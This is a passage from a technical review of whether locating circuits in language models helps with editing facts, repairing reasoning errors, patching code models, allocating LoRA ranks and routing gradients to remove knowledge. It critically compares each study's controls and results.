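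For comparison, they chose components by causal tracing and by attribution patching, which estimates patching effects from gradients as EAP does. They also tried random components, random MLP blocks, all MLP blocks and the whole model. Most of these selections had the same number of parameters. In each case they fine-tuned only the chosen parameters, using a loss with three terms:

loss = λ₁ · L(new answers) + λ₂ · L(other facts) + λ₃ · L(ordinary text)

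The last two terms discourage side effects, and the λ values set the balance.

When the researchers edited the model to give 16 or 64 athletes a new sport, all the edits worked about equally well on the original prompts, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' results. But when the model had to choose the sport from a list, only the fact-lookup edit carried over well. With it, the model chose the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than with the other edits. The fact-lookup edit also did best on multiple-choice versions of the CounterFact edits, but it had only a small advantage when the researchers changed all the athletes in one sport to golfers.

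The table gives the results of a related task, in which the model had to forget the sport of every basketball player. Lower accuracy is better in the two columns about basketball players.

| Part tuned | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup blocks | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
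| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

Choosing components by their effect on the output worked much worse than tuning the whole model without localising. Targeting fact lookup beat tuning the whole model by only 8.6 percentage points, and both edits brought accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports. Most of the contrast in this table therefore comes from how badly the output-based choices did.

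The random edit isn't a fair control here, because it barely changed the answers even on the original prompt. The learning rate may be the reason. In their editing experiments, Guo and colleagues tuned it separately for fact lookup, causal tracing and the whole model, but reused the causal tracing rate for random components. Random MLP blocks are a better control, because they got the fact-lookup rate. The fact-lookup blocks also outperformed these random blocks on multiple-choice questions after the editing tasks.

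The results were less clear for ordinary rephrasing. Edits to fact-lookup components generally carried over best to paraphrases of CounterFact statements, but edits to random components did better when the researchers made the edits in four successive batches. In a separate experiment that set individual weights to zero instead of tuning them, results on the paraphrase test did not differ significantly between locations.

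### Relearning half of the facts

A stricter test of erasure is whether retraining can easily restore the supposedly erased facts. Guo and colleagues split the edited athletes into two halves, retrained the model with LoRA on the true sports of one half, and then tested it on the other half. If the edit had only blocked access to the facts, retraining on some athletes might restore access to all of them.

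After the model was edited and then retrained on half of the original answers, it recovered up to 63% of the other half if causal tracing had chosen the edits, but only about 20% after fact-lookup edits. However, editing random parts, all MLP blocks or the whole model did about as well as fact lookup on this test. The result is good evidence against using causal tracing to guide erasure, but weak evidence that finding the lookup blocks is necessary.

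Only this task gave a useful comparison. After the CounterFact edits, no model relearned more than 7% of the answers. When the edits changed all the athletes in one sport to golfers, every model recovered fully, because learning the true sport of half of them revealed the sport of the rest. These tests deliberately retrain the model on edited facts, and ordinary later training on other text could affect an edit differently.

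The researchers also used probes to look for the original sport in the edited models. After output-based edits, probes could still read it in the early layers with almost perfect accuracy. After fact-lookup edits, probes found it least often. This difference is partly built into the comparison, because changing a late layer can't affect the activations in earlier layers, so a probe there will still find the original information. Editing an equal number of other components in the same early layers would show whether the lookup blocks themselves matter or only their depth. In Gemma-2-9B, tuning random MLP blocks, all MLP blocks or the whole model did about as well as fact lookup on this test.

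The lookup blocks are also a large target, with 1.13 billion parameters in one of the CounterFact comparisons. Guo and colleagues therefore located a stage of processing that many facts share, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing identifies the best layer for each fact. The two studies are compatible, because knowing which stage to edit may make a change hold up better across question formats even if tracing an individual fact doesn't help to choose a layer.

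### Knowledge circuits and multi-step questions

A map of how the model uses a fact after retrieving it may explain why some edits don't carry over. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such maps in GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and a small Llama-style model. They used ACDC with zero ablation and judged each edge by its effect on the log-probability of the right answer. They built one circuit for each type of knowledge, such as a country's official language.

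In the prompt "The official language of France is", mover heads attend to the subject, "France", and carry information about it to the last token. Relation heads attend to the words for the relation, "official language", and promote related tokens. MLP blocks add to this information, so the answer builds up over several layers.

To test the circuits, the researchers ran them alone and checked whether the right answer was among the top ten predictions. On the examples used to build them, the circuits in GPT-2 medium succeeded 73% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the full model. On new examples, the circuits averaged 47% and the full model 44%. Random circuits of the same size scored zero, but they are as weak a baseline here as in the entity-tracking study. Results varied widely between circuits. On new examples, the circuit for matching landmarks to countries scored 36%, compared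 with 16% for the full model, but the circuit for the colours inside fruits scored 13%, compared with 93% for the full model.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues found that ROME mainly adds the new information at the edited layer, and later mover heads carry it to the last token, so the edit relies on the model's existing route for delivering the fact. After fine-tuning, the new answer entered the computation directly and dominated later predictions. Although both edits can produce the right word, these patterns don't show that the model can reason with the new fact.

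Multi-step questions test whether editing a fact also changes the answers that depend on it. Suppose we use ROME to change the capital of France to Lyon, then ask for the capital of the country where the Louvre stands. The model first has to work out that the country is France. ROME's edit responds to a key that the model computes at the word "France", but the question doesn't contain that word. If the model works out "France" only after the edited layer has run, that layer can't supply the new capital, and the model may still answer "Paris".

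An edit can also fail when it changes the first step. Suppose we use ROME to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in the model, then ask which language people speak in the city where the tower stands. ROME chooses the new value to make the model output "Rome" after a particular prompt. That objective doesn't require later components to be able to use the value to look up the city's language. The edit may therefore be shallow, meaning that it changes an answer without changing the conclusions that should follow from it.

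CaKE (circuit-aware knowledge editing) is meant to fix this by training the model on examples that require it to use the new fact in further reasoning. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that includes CaKE, a related method for multi-step questions called MCircKE, and versions of ROME and MEMIT that edit only MLP layers belonging to a circuit. The paper reports no results for any of these fact-editing methods. To show that the circuit contributes to CaKE's results, researchers would need to compare CaKE with training on the same number of multi-step examples chosen without a circuit. Otherwise, any improvement could come just from training on such questions.

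### Tuning inside and outside the circuit

Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, found that a circuit holding a fact was harder to edit than other parts of the model. They used mask learning to select individual parameters of GPT-2 that could be used to distinguish true statements about categories from false ones. They then fine-tuned these parameters on 198 altered facts, such as "A British Shorthair is a kind of dog", and measured how probable the new answer became.

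A circuit with half of the model's parameters learned the new answers less well than the other half did. Two random halves did not differ in this way, so the difference depended on which parameters the mask selected for the circuit. The whole model learned the new answers best. Ge and colleagues suggest that the parameters that already hold the knowledge are harder to change.

Two details make this explanation uncertain. First, a circuit found with a grammar task was also harder to edit than the rest of the model, so the resistance isn't specific to parameters that store facts about categories. Circuits for different tasks do overlap more than expected by chance, though (13–18% for circuits with 5% of the parameters, compared with 5% for random selections). Second, the paper describes the parameters outside the edited part as being kept at zero. If so, the experiment compares two cut-down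 models and doesn't show what happens when we edit one part of a complete model.

Smaller circuits were even harder to edit, but they also had fewer parameters to train. Editing a random selection of the same size would show how much of the difficulty comes from size alone.

CircuitKIT's tests include this kind of control, though they involve learning a task rather than changing facts. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 500 examples from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They trained either the 30% of components that a circuit method ranked highest, a random 30%, or the whole model. The last two columns give perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better and the original model scored 11.05.

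| Circuit method | Accuracy, circuit | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, whole model | Perplexity, circuit | Perplexity, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 69.7% | 66.7% | 67.7% | 12.1 | 14.2 |
| EAP-IG | 67.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 12.0 | 20.6 |
| EAP | 65.3% | 65.7% | 68.3% | 14.1 | 22.0 |

The largest advantage of any selection method over a random selection was 3 percentage points, or 9 of the 300 test questions, in a single training run. Across 16 combinations of selection method and model, the average difference was −0.1 points. Training fewer parameters protected the model's general abilities, but random selections protected them about as well, with perplexities of 11.7 to 13.9.

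Of the three fine-tuning studies, this one has the clearest controlled comparison, and it found no benefit from localisation. But the task may have been too easy to reveal one. The model's accuracy before training was 41.3% in this test but 75.5% in a standard evaluation of the same dataset, so part of the training may have taught the model the expected answer format. It could learn that by updating any of many different sets of parameters.

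Localisation mattered much more when Seth and colleagues removed components. After they removed the 30% that IBCircuit ranked lowest, the model kept 98.6% of its BoolQ accuracy, compared with 51.9% after a random removal. EAP-IG's ranking did little better than random, at 57.1%. Fine-tuning can make up for a poor choice of components by adjusting the ones selected, but removal can't. The equivalent controlled test for facts would edit the same facts in lookup blocks, in random blocks at the same depth and in the whole model, with training settings tuned separately for each. It would then compare the results on multi-step questions.

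## Can reasoning errors be repaired by tuning only the components involved?

Researchers have repaired some reasoning errors by tuning less than 2% of a model's components, but there is little evidence that the repairs depended on locating those components. In the most direct test, training every component worked about as well. Finding the right place in the model's written solution made a clearer difference.

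Long answers make it harder to find the components responsible for an error. When a model completes "John gave a drink to", the answer is a single token, so a researcher knows where to measure the logit difference. The solution to a word problem may have a hundred tokens, which the model generates one at a time, reading each back as input. A wrong step near the start can spoil the final answer even if every later step follows correctly from it. A circuit search at the final number would then find the components that did the last calculation, which may be working properly. The researcher has to locate the error in the text before looking for it in the model.

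### Finding the pivotal token

Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, search in both places. They use GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems built from 100 templates with changing names and numbers. For each problem, they collect one right and one wrong solution from the same model, one by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and the other by random sampling. They can only use problems where sampling produces the opposite result from greedy decoding, so the model must solve each problem on some attempts and fail on others.

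The simplest way to locate the error is to take the first token where the two solutions differ, but that token may not affect the answer. In one problem about fourth graders, the solutions first differ after the word "girls", where one has a comma and the other a full stop. When the researchers had the model continue from the full stop, it still reached the right answer.

They therefore developed a second way, the branching method, which looks for the token that changes the outcome:

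1. Give the model the first token of the wrong solution and let it finish by greedy decoding.
2. If the final answer is right, add the next token of the wrong solution and try again.
3. Stop when the final answer is wrong. The token added last is the pivotal token.

In the example, the model can follow the wrong solution as far as "6 girls were absent, but" and still recover. It would normally write "the" next and solve the problem. If the next word is "no", it fails, so "no" is the pivotal token. When greedy decoding gives the wrong solution, the researchers instead search the right one for the token that turns failure into success.

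The branching method relies on a single completion at each step, so it can miss a token that lowers the chance of success, for example from 90% to 60%, without changing the greedy answer. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) instead samples 64 continuations at each position and looks for sharp drops in the share that succeed. When the researchers removed a token at one of these drops and let the model continue from there, it could often solve the problem again. The method needs many more completions than branching, and small drops remain hard to detect because an estimate near 50% from 64 samples has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

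The first mistake a human reader marks in a solution may not be the point after which the model fails. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) looked for the first token after which none of 64 sampled continuations succeeded. In a substantial share of cases, this was not the token that human annotators marked as the error. A model can sometimes recover from a visible mistake, and a harmless-looking word can commit it to a wrong approach.

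### Doubling outputs to choose components

Once Prakash, Ren and colleagues have the pivotal token, each problem becomes a one-token task like IOI. The model reads the solution up to "but", and the researchers compare the logits of "the" and "no". They then use mask learning to find the components that favour "the", but here the switch m scales a component's output instead of mixing in a corrupted activation:

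new output = (1 + m) · old output

A switch at 1 doubles the output, and a switch at 0 leaves it alone. The switches cover the MLP neurons and the queries, keys and values of the attention heads. The search minimises

loss = −(logit of desired token − logit of undesired token) + λ · (sum of all switches)

Suppose the logit for "no" is 1 higher than the logit for "the". One head raises "the" relative to "no" by 0.6, and a neuron raises it by 0.5. If we ignore effects on later layers, doubling both adds another 1.1, which puts "the" ahead by 0.1. The λ term keeps a switch off unless doubling that component raises the logit difference enough to outweigh the penalty.

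The doubling is only a way to choose components. The researchers then return to the original model and train only the weights of the chosen components, for up to 50 steps, using the same logit difference. They expect this circuit-restricted tuning to work because there is evidence that fine-tuning often strengthens circuits a model already has.

### What the mask adds

To separate the effects of the two searches, Prakash, Ren and colleagues also trained the models on the same pivotal tokens without the mask, so that any component could change. The table shows the gains with the branching method, in percentage points, on 2,000 test problems. These problems have new names and numbers but come from the same 100 templates.

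| Model | Accuracy before | Gain with mask | Gain without mask | Gain with LoRA | Share of components in mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 | 1.59% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 0.17% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 0.25% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 0.44% |

The mask slightly improved accuracy in two models and slightly reduced it in the other two. The average gain was 7.2 points with the mask and 7.5 without it, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.5 points across three runs. Locating the components therefore did not improve accuracy.

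The method used to locate the error in the text made a difference. Branching did better in every model, with or without the mask, than the simpler method of taking the first difference between the two solutions. The simpler method's average gain was only 3.2 points with the mask and 4.8 without, although the two methods gave training sets of similar size. A likely reason is that the first difference is often trivial, such as a comma in place of a full stop, so training on it teaches the model little about the problem.

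The results show that training a small part of the model can be enough. But the researchers didn't train a random set of components of the same size for comparison, so we don't know whether the choice of components mattered. The percentages also make the masks look smaller than they are, because they count a whole attention head the same as a single neuron. In Gemma-2-2B, the mask selected an average of 180 of the 208 query heads, so the search ruled out few of them.

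One possible reason the mask has little effect is that the components a task depends on change during training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits through ordinary fine-tuning of two models and found large shifts, especially in attention. A mask found before training may therefore freeze components that the model would otherwise have come to use.

Training on branching data did little harm to the models' other abilities, so there was little need to restrict the training to protect them. On four tests of general knowledge and truthfulness, no model lost more than 0.6 points, with or without the mask. The mask helped with the simpler method's data. In Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on a trivia test fell by 4.0 points without the mask and by 0.4 with it. The mask may therefore limit the damage when the training data target the wrong tokens.

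LoRA improved accuracy more than circuit-restricted tuning in two models and less in the other two. Its side effects were also small, except in Gemma-2-2B, which lost 2.0 points on the truthfulness test. This comparison provides little evidence about localisation because the training data differed too. LoRA was trained on the original training problems, while circuit-restricted tuning used the pivotal tokens. LoRA was very sensitive to the learning rate. In OLMo-2-7B, the best rate raised accuracy from 73.9% to 74.6%, while the highest rate tested lowered it to 44.2%.

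*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that would be a better comparison, because it locates important tokens without searching for components. It starts from correct solutions, replaces each token with the model's next most probable choices, and classifies a token as critical if every reasonable replacement leads to a wrong answer. Training then concentrates on those tokens. If this worked as well as circuit-restricted tuning on the same problems, the search for components would be unnecessary.

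### Error circuits

In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) look for components to silence rather than strengthen. They define an error circuit as a sparse set of units that can be suppressed to correct the model's failures while leaving its correct answers intact. This reverses the usual definition of a circuit as the part that produces a behaviour.

Strengthening a helpful component and silencing a harmful one can both fix the same error. Suppose one component adds 2 logits to the right token and another adds 3 to the wrong one. Doubling the first component's output puts the right token ahead by 4 to 3, and silencing the second puts it ahead by 2 to 0. We therefore can't infer from a successful repair whether a sound mechanism was too weak or a faulty one was too strong.

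RESCUE searches only the MLP blocks. In the models it studies, each block has three weight matrices, and the units it searches are the rows of these matrices, each of which produces one number. Liu and colleagues first run the model on problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and separate the right solutions from the wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another language model, then corrects each wrong solution with as few changes as possible. In one problem, a leaf blower costs $200 before a 20% discount, and the model calculates 200 − 20 = 180. The correction changes this to 200 − 40 = 160 and updates the total, but keeps the other steps.

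The search for the error circuit has three stages:

1. **Supervised search.** Mask learning adjusts a switch for each unit to make the corrected solutions more probable and to keep the model's right solutions probable. A limit on how many units may be off in each matrix keeps the circuit small.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model, with the chosen units silenced, writes four solutions to each problem it had failed. Each solution gets a reward for the right final answer and for the quality of its reasoning, which another language model judges. Training then adjusts the switches to make the better solutions more probable.
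3. **Pruning.** The algorithm turns silenced units back on in groups, starting with those it had silenced least firmly. A group stays on if accuracy on both the failed and the solved problems remains within a set tolerance.

The second stage is needed because a corrected solution always gives the model a sound text to continue. When the model writes freely, it has to continue from its own earlier steps, and a unit might cause errors only then. For each problem, the method compares the four solutions using

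advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the four solutions earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four earn the same reward, the advantages are zero, so the comparison provides no guidance and the method relies more on the corrected solution.

Finally, Liu and colleagues turn every unit back on and tune only the rows in the error circuit, using the corrected solutions. They silence units only to choose what to train, just as Constructive Circuit Amplification uses doubling.

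### Results on GSM8K

In the main experiment, the researchers repaired a mixed set of GSM8K failures. The error circuits contained about 1.5% of the MLP rows in Qwen3-8B and 1.4% in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K test questions not used in the repair, and average accuracy on eight other benchmarks, ranging from common sense to statistics.

| Version of the model | GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | Other tests, Qwen3-8B | Other tests, Llama-3.1-8B |
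|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 73% | 66.63% | 62.38% |
| Error circuit silenced, no tuning | 84% | 76% | – | – |
| Error circuit tuned | 91% | 77% | 66.63% | 61.25% |
| Circuit from supervised search tuned | 87% | 73% | 65.00% | 60.00% |
| LoRA | 88% | 50% | 66.75% | 56.63% |

Tuning the error circuit gave the best GSM8K result in both models. It also did better than tuning the circuit from the supervised search alone, so the two later stages seem to help. The gain carried over to harder maths problems in Qwen3-8B, where accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 75% to 78%, but in Llama it fell from 48% to 47%.

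The comparison with LoRA is less convincing. In Qwen3-8B, LoRA was only 3 points behind and did just as well on the other tests. The main experiments used a single random seed, so we can't tell how much of that lead is chance. LoRA damaged Llama badly, with accuracy on multi-step arithmetic, one of the eight other tests, falling from 73% to 38%. The OLMo-2-7B results show that a poor learning rate alone can cause this kind of collapse, so the 27-point lead over LoRA in Llama may mostly reflect a bad LoRA run.

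Silencing the error circuit in the untuned Llama model gave 76%, almost as much as tuning the circuit. In Qwen3-8B, tuning gave 7 points more than silencing. This may be because training can add something new to the rows, which silencing can't do.

### Repaired problems and new problems

The paper's most striking results are on the repair sets, the collections of failures the researchers set out to fix. In Llama, accuracy on the mixed set rose from 6.0% to 75.5%. But these scores include the three-quarters of the problems used for training, so a model that memorised those problems and failed all the others would score 75%.

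When models were tuned to repair medical errors, almost none of the improvement carried over to new questions. On sets of failed questions from MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, accuracy rose from 3% to 78.5% in Qwen3-8B and from 0% to 81% in Llama. On the public MedMCQA test, Qwen3-8B went from 59% to 60% and Llama stayed at 59%. Llama also lost 2.6 points on the eight other tests.

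Liu and colleagues also built sets of 100 problems that share one type of error, such as miscalculating an average after dropping the lowest score. In each model, they found a separate error circuit for each of five error types. Silencing these circuits, without any tuning, raised accuracy on the full sets from 0–36% to 76–95%. The researchers used 80 problems from each set for training and held out 20. A model that scored 95% must have solved at least 15 of the held-out problems, so the improvement extended beyond the training problems, but one that scored 76% might have solved none of them.

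The held-out problems follow the same pattern as the training problems, so the circuits might still depend on the wording. To check this, the researchers had Gemini rephrase every problem without changing its numbers or logic. They then silenced the original circuits again without any new search or tuning. Accuracy rose by an average of 15.0 points in Qwen3-8B and 46.2 points in Llama.

| Average over five types of error | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
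|---|---|---|
| Original wording, circuit silenced | 89% | 94% |
| New wording, nothing silenced | 10% | 29% |
| New wording, same circuit silenced | 25% | 75% |

Most of the effect survived the change of wording in Llama, but most of it disappeared in Qwen3-8B. On the problems about dropping the lowest score, silencing Qwen3-8B's circuit gave 94% with the original wording but 16% with the new one. Silencing a circuit that contained the cause of the error should work with both wordings.

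When Liu and colleagues repeated the whole search on four of the rephrased sets, the new circuits raised accuracy to 94–96%. They take this as evidence that the method is robust. It could also mean that the search can find rows to silence for almost any collection of similar prompts, whether or not those rows cause the error. Measuring how many rows the circuits for the two wordings share would help to decide, since they should share many if the search found the same fault twice.

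For two types of error in each model, the researchers ran a control that started from ten random masks with the same number of rows and used the same supervised and reinforcement-learning stages. Silencing the resulting circuits gave average accuracies of 0% to 13.5%, compared with 90–95% for the located circuits. The model usually failed these problems, so almost any change might fix a few by luck. The control rules out luck as the main explanation and is good evidence that silencing only works with particular rows.

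The ablation test doesn't show whether the choice of components matters for tuning. In Seth and colleagues' tests, that choice could matter a great deal for removal but hardly mattered for fine-tuning. The missing control would tune a random 1.4% of the rows on the same corrected solutions and compare the GSM8K results with those from tuning the selected rows.

Developers may also want to repair errors as they come up. When Liu and colleagues fixed the five types of error one after another, average accuracy across the five sets reached 91% in Qwen3-8B and 93% in Llama, and no earlier repair lost more than 8 points of accuracy. However, Llama's accuracy on MATH-500, a separate benchmark, fell from 48% to 42%.

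### Patching code models without training

Repairs also have to correct many tokens when a language model writes computer code. Software libraries change, and a model trained on an old version keeps using functions or settings that no longer exist. *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fixes such errors with ASTRA, which calculates the change to the weights directly from a set of equations, as ROME does for facts. ROME sets one new value, whereas ASTRA had to correct an average of 85 to 293 token predictions per problem, counted over four wordings of the same request.

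In one example, a function called wait_for no longer accepts a setting called "loop". The model should close the bracket but prefers a comma, after which it would add the old setting. ASTRA gives the model the correct code and finds every token that doesn't lead its strongest rival by at least 5 logits. It then selects MLP neurons by how strongly they affect these contests:

score = sum over failing tokens of |activation · (output direction · contrast direction)|

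The contrast direction is the direction in the residual stream that raises the right token's score relative to its rival's. The formula omits a scaling factor. It uses the absolute value so that neurons pushing towards the wrong token can also be chosen, since the patch can redirect them.

Each neuron can affect many tokens, so fixing one may break another. Suppose token A needs 6 more logits and token B needs 3. One unit of the correction for A raises A's lead by 2 but lowers B's by 1, and the correction for B has the reverse effect. If we fix A first, with 3 units, B then needs 6 logits instead of 3. Fixing B with 3 units takes 3 logits away from A, which falls short again. Solving both requirements together,

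2x − y = 6
−x + 2y = 3

gives 5 units for A and 4 for B, and both tokens reach the margin. Later layers also react to the change, so ASTRA applies the patch, checks the tokens again and repeats the calculation up to ten times.

Across three models and two programming languages, the repaired models wrote code that passed all the tests 66.7% of the time, compared with 20.1% before the repair and 48.4% for the best earlier method. A repair took 2.7 seconds on average. When Gu and colleagues corrected the tokens one after another instead of together, the success rate fell by 34.2 points. Replacing their method of selecting neurons with either of two gradient-based scores lowered it by 8 to 11 points. The method of calculating the patch therefore mattered more than the choice among these three selection methods. The paper doesn't compare them with choosing neurons at random, so it doesn't show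 how much selection contributes in total.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the neurons behind a failure are the best ones to patch. They calculated a patch that could use any neuron in the selected layers and noted which neurons contributed most to it. These had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.15 to 0.20 with the neurons that scored highest for the failure, compared with about 0.02 for unrelated sets. A neuron gets a high failure score if it is active and already pushes strongly for or against the right token. To carry a patch, it only has to be active at the right moments, because the patch supplies a new direction. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that the location tracing identifies for a fact is a poor guide to where to edit it.

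The patches worked even when the researchers described the task in wording unlike any of the four versions. The side effects on unrelated code were small in the two larger models and more noticeable in the smallest, which has 1 billion parameters. But each repair started from the original weights and used a correct solution to the same programming task that the model then had to solve, so a model could pass by learning to reproduce that solution. To show that it had learned the new version of a function, the researchers would have to test it on other programs that use the same function.

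## Can localisation be used to direct training itself, and do edits survive later training?

Localisation can help researchers choose which parts of a model to fine-tune, but the gains are modest and may partly have other explanations. Researchers can also choose a location in advance and train the model so that unwanted knowledge collects there. In small models, deleting that part works about as well as never training on the unwanted text. Edits to models that are already trained seem less durable, because the models can quickly relearn what an edit removed if later training covers the same material.

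### Giving more capacity to the layers that change

Each matrix that LoRA adds to the model's weights is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. For a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a rank of 8 means training 8 × 2,000 = 16,000 numbers instead of a million. A higher rank allows a more complex change. Standard LoRA uses the same rank for every matrix it adds.

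CircuitLoRA sets the rank by layer. Wang, Hu and colleagues developed it after finding that fine-tuning on arithmetic changed many edges in Pythia-1.4B's circuits. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the task and find its circuit before and after.
2. Measure how much each edge's score changed, and combine the changes into a score for each layer.
3. Select the five layers, out of 24, with the highest scores.
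4. Fine-tune the original model again, with a rank of 32 in those layers and 8 in the others.

The researchers compared this with uniform ranks and with a control, RandomLoRA, that gives the higher rank to five randomly chosen layers. The averages below cover all nine arithmetic tasks.

| Method | Rank in selected layers | Rank elsewhere | Share of parameters trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
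| LoRA | 16 | 16 | 0.88% | 86.3% |
| RandomLoRA | 32 | 8 | 0.72% | 84.8% |
| CircuitLoRA | 32 | 8 | 0.72% | 88.7% |
| LoRA | 32 | 32 | 1.75% | 88.5% |

The paper reports an average gain of 2.46% over LoRA, which matches the difference in percentage points between the first and third rows. One task, continuing number sequences, accounts for 40% of the total gain. The comparison with RandomLoRA is a better test of localisation because only the choice of layers is meant to differ. CircuitLoRA outperformed RandomLoRA by 4.0 points on average. Random placement did worse than uniform ranks, so uneven ranks alone did not produce the gain.

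The learning rate may have contributed to CircuitLoRA's gains, however. CircuitLoRA usually used a higher rate in the selected layers than elsewhere. On number sequences, where it gained most, the rate in those layers was twice the one for uniform LoRA. The paper doesn't list the rates for RandomLoRA, so we can't tell whether the control had the same advantage. The researchers also used the same held-out problems to find the circuits and to measure accuracy, though choosing five layers can leak only a little information about the test problems.

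They also tested a larger version, with ranks of 64 and 32, which beat uniform LoRA at rank 32 by 1.2 points on average. The paper reports that this version trains 1.42% of the parameters, compared with 1.75% for uniform LoRA. But no layer has a rank below 32, so the share should be higher than uniform LoRA's, at about 2.1%. The reported figure would fit ranks of 64 and 16. Either the ranks or the parameter count must be wrong, which makes the comparison unreliable.

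CircuitLoRA's main practical drawback is that choosing how to fine-tune requires a model that has already been fine-tuned. The full procedure takes two training runs and two circuit searches, and the paper doesn't report how much extra compute this takes. A partial shortcut is to reuse circuits from simpler tasks. On two-step arithmetic problems, using the combined circuits for the separate steps to select layers gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the task's own circuit and 62.3% for random layers.

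### Setting the ranks before fine-tuning

Zhang, Liu and Cheng (2026), in *IFCLoRA*, avoid the first training run. Their method examines the untrained-for-the-task model on 128 examples. It ablates each query, key, value and output matrix in the attention layers and measures how much the outputs of the next 15 such matrices change. These effects become the edges of a graph. Each matrix then gets a score for how strongly it lies on paths from the model's input to its output:

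score = (path strength)^0.75 · (gradient sensitivity)^0.25

Gradient sensitivity estimates how strongly the matrix's output affects the loss. The score gives more weight to path strength in the graph than to gradient sensitivity. A matrix with a path strength of 1 and a sensitivity of 1/16 scores 0.5, while one with the two values reversed scores 0.125. Matrices with higher scores get higher ranks, between 2 and 32, with an average of 8. The method also uses the measured changes to choose the directions in which each added matrix can initially alter the model's activations.

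The table gives accuracy on GSM8K after fine-tuning on a separate set of maths problems. GoRA is an earlier method that allocates ranks using only gradients.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform LoRA | 67.8% | 42.1% |
| IFCLoRA's ranks, shuffled between matrices | 68.8% | 46.4% |
| IFCLoRA's ranks | 71.1% | 51.7% |
| IFCLoRA's ranks and starting directions | 72.5% | 55.6% |
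| GoRA | 72.2% | 54.2% |

Shuffling keeps the same set of ranks but breaks the link between rank and location. Correct placement raised scores by 2.3 points in one model and 5.3 in the other, which is good evidence that location matters here. But shuffled ranks still beat uniform ones, so part of the gain came from something other than placement. The full method's lead over GoRA was small, and GoRA was ahead in two of four comparisons on coding and conversation tests. Tracing effects between components may therefore add little to the information gradients already provide.

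Calibration took 34 minutes, on top of about three and a half hours of fine-tuning. The graph leaves out the MLP blocks, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as an approximation rather than a full circuit. Both methods use localisation only to decide how much each part of the model can change. In the fine-tuning experiments on facts and reasoning, restricting training to a circuit rarely improved accuracy. LoRA with uneven ranks may work better because it still lets every layer adapt.

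### Choosing where knowledge will go

The clamping experiments in toy models controlled part of a network during training to learn how a circuit forms. Gradient routing exerts control during training for a practical purpose, to confine a capability to a part of the network that researchers can later delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by multiplying gradients by a mask that depends on the training text:

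routed gradient = m · ordinary gradient

With m = 1, training proceeds as usual, and with m = 0, the text causes no update along that path. A negative m reverses the update. The mask changes what the model learns from its predictions but not the predictions themselves.

They tested the method on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove knowledge of stories about forests and trees. They added extra neurons to some layers. During training, for selected tokens in the forest stories, the masks allowed normal updates to these neurons but reduced or reversed updates to the original neurons in the same layers. Other stories updated all the model's parameters. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage.

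Labels for unwanted text are often incomplete. When only some of the forest stories had labels, gradient routing removed more knowledge than leaving the labelled stories out of the training data. Cloud and colleagues call the likely reason absorption. Once the extra neurons help predict forest stories, they also become active on unlabelled ones and reduce the error there, which leaves the rest of the model less to learn from those stories.

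A comparison with another modular design supports this explanation. In that design, one set of MLP blocks handled only the labelled forest stories, and another handled everything else, including the unlabelled forest stories. The forest blocks therefore couldn't contribute to processing the unlabelled stories, and deleting those blocks removed the knowledge only when every forest story had a label.

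Absorption also spreads to related concepts. In a 303-million-parameter model, the researchers routed updates for the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. This spread helps when labels are narrow, but deleting that part of the model may remove more than intended.

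Routing also worsens performance on everything else, and the damage grows with the amount of text routed. In a model with 700 million parameters, the team routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so the deletion was not yet selective. After 32 steps of repair training on ordinary text and a short attempt to relearn virology from two examples, the loss remained 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

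### Selective gradient masking

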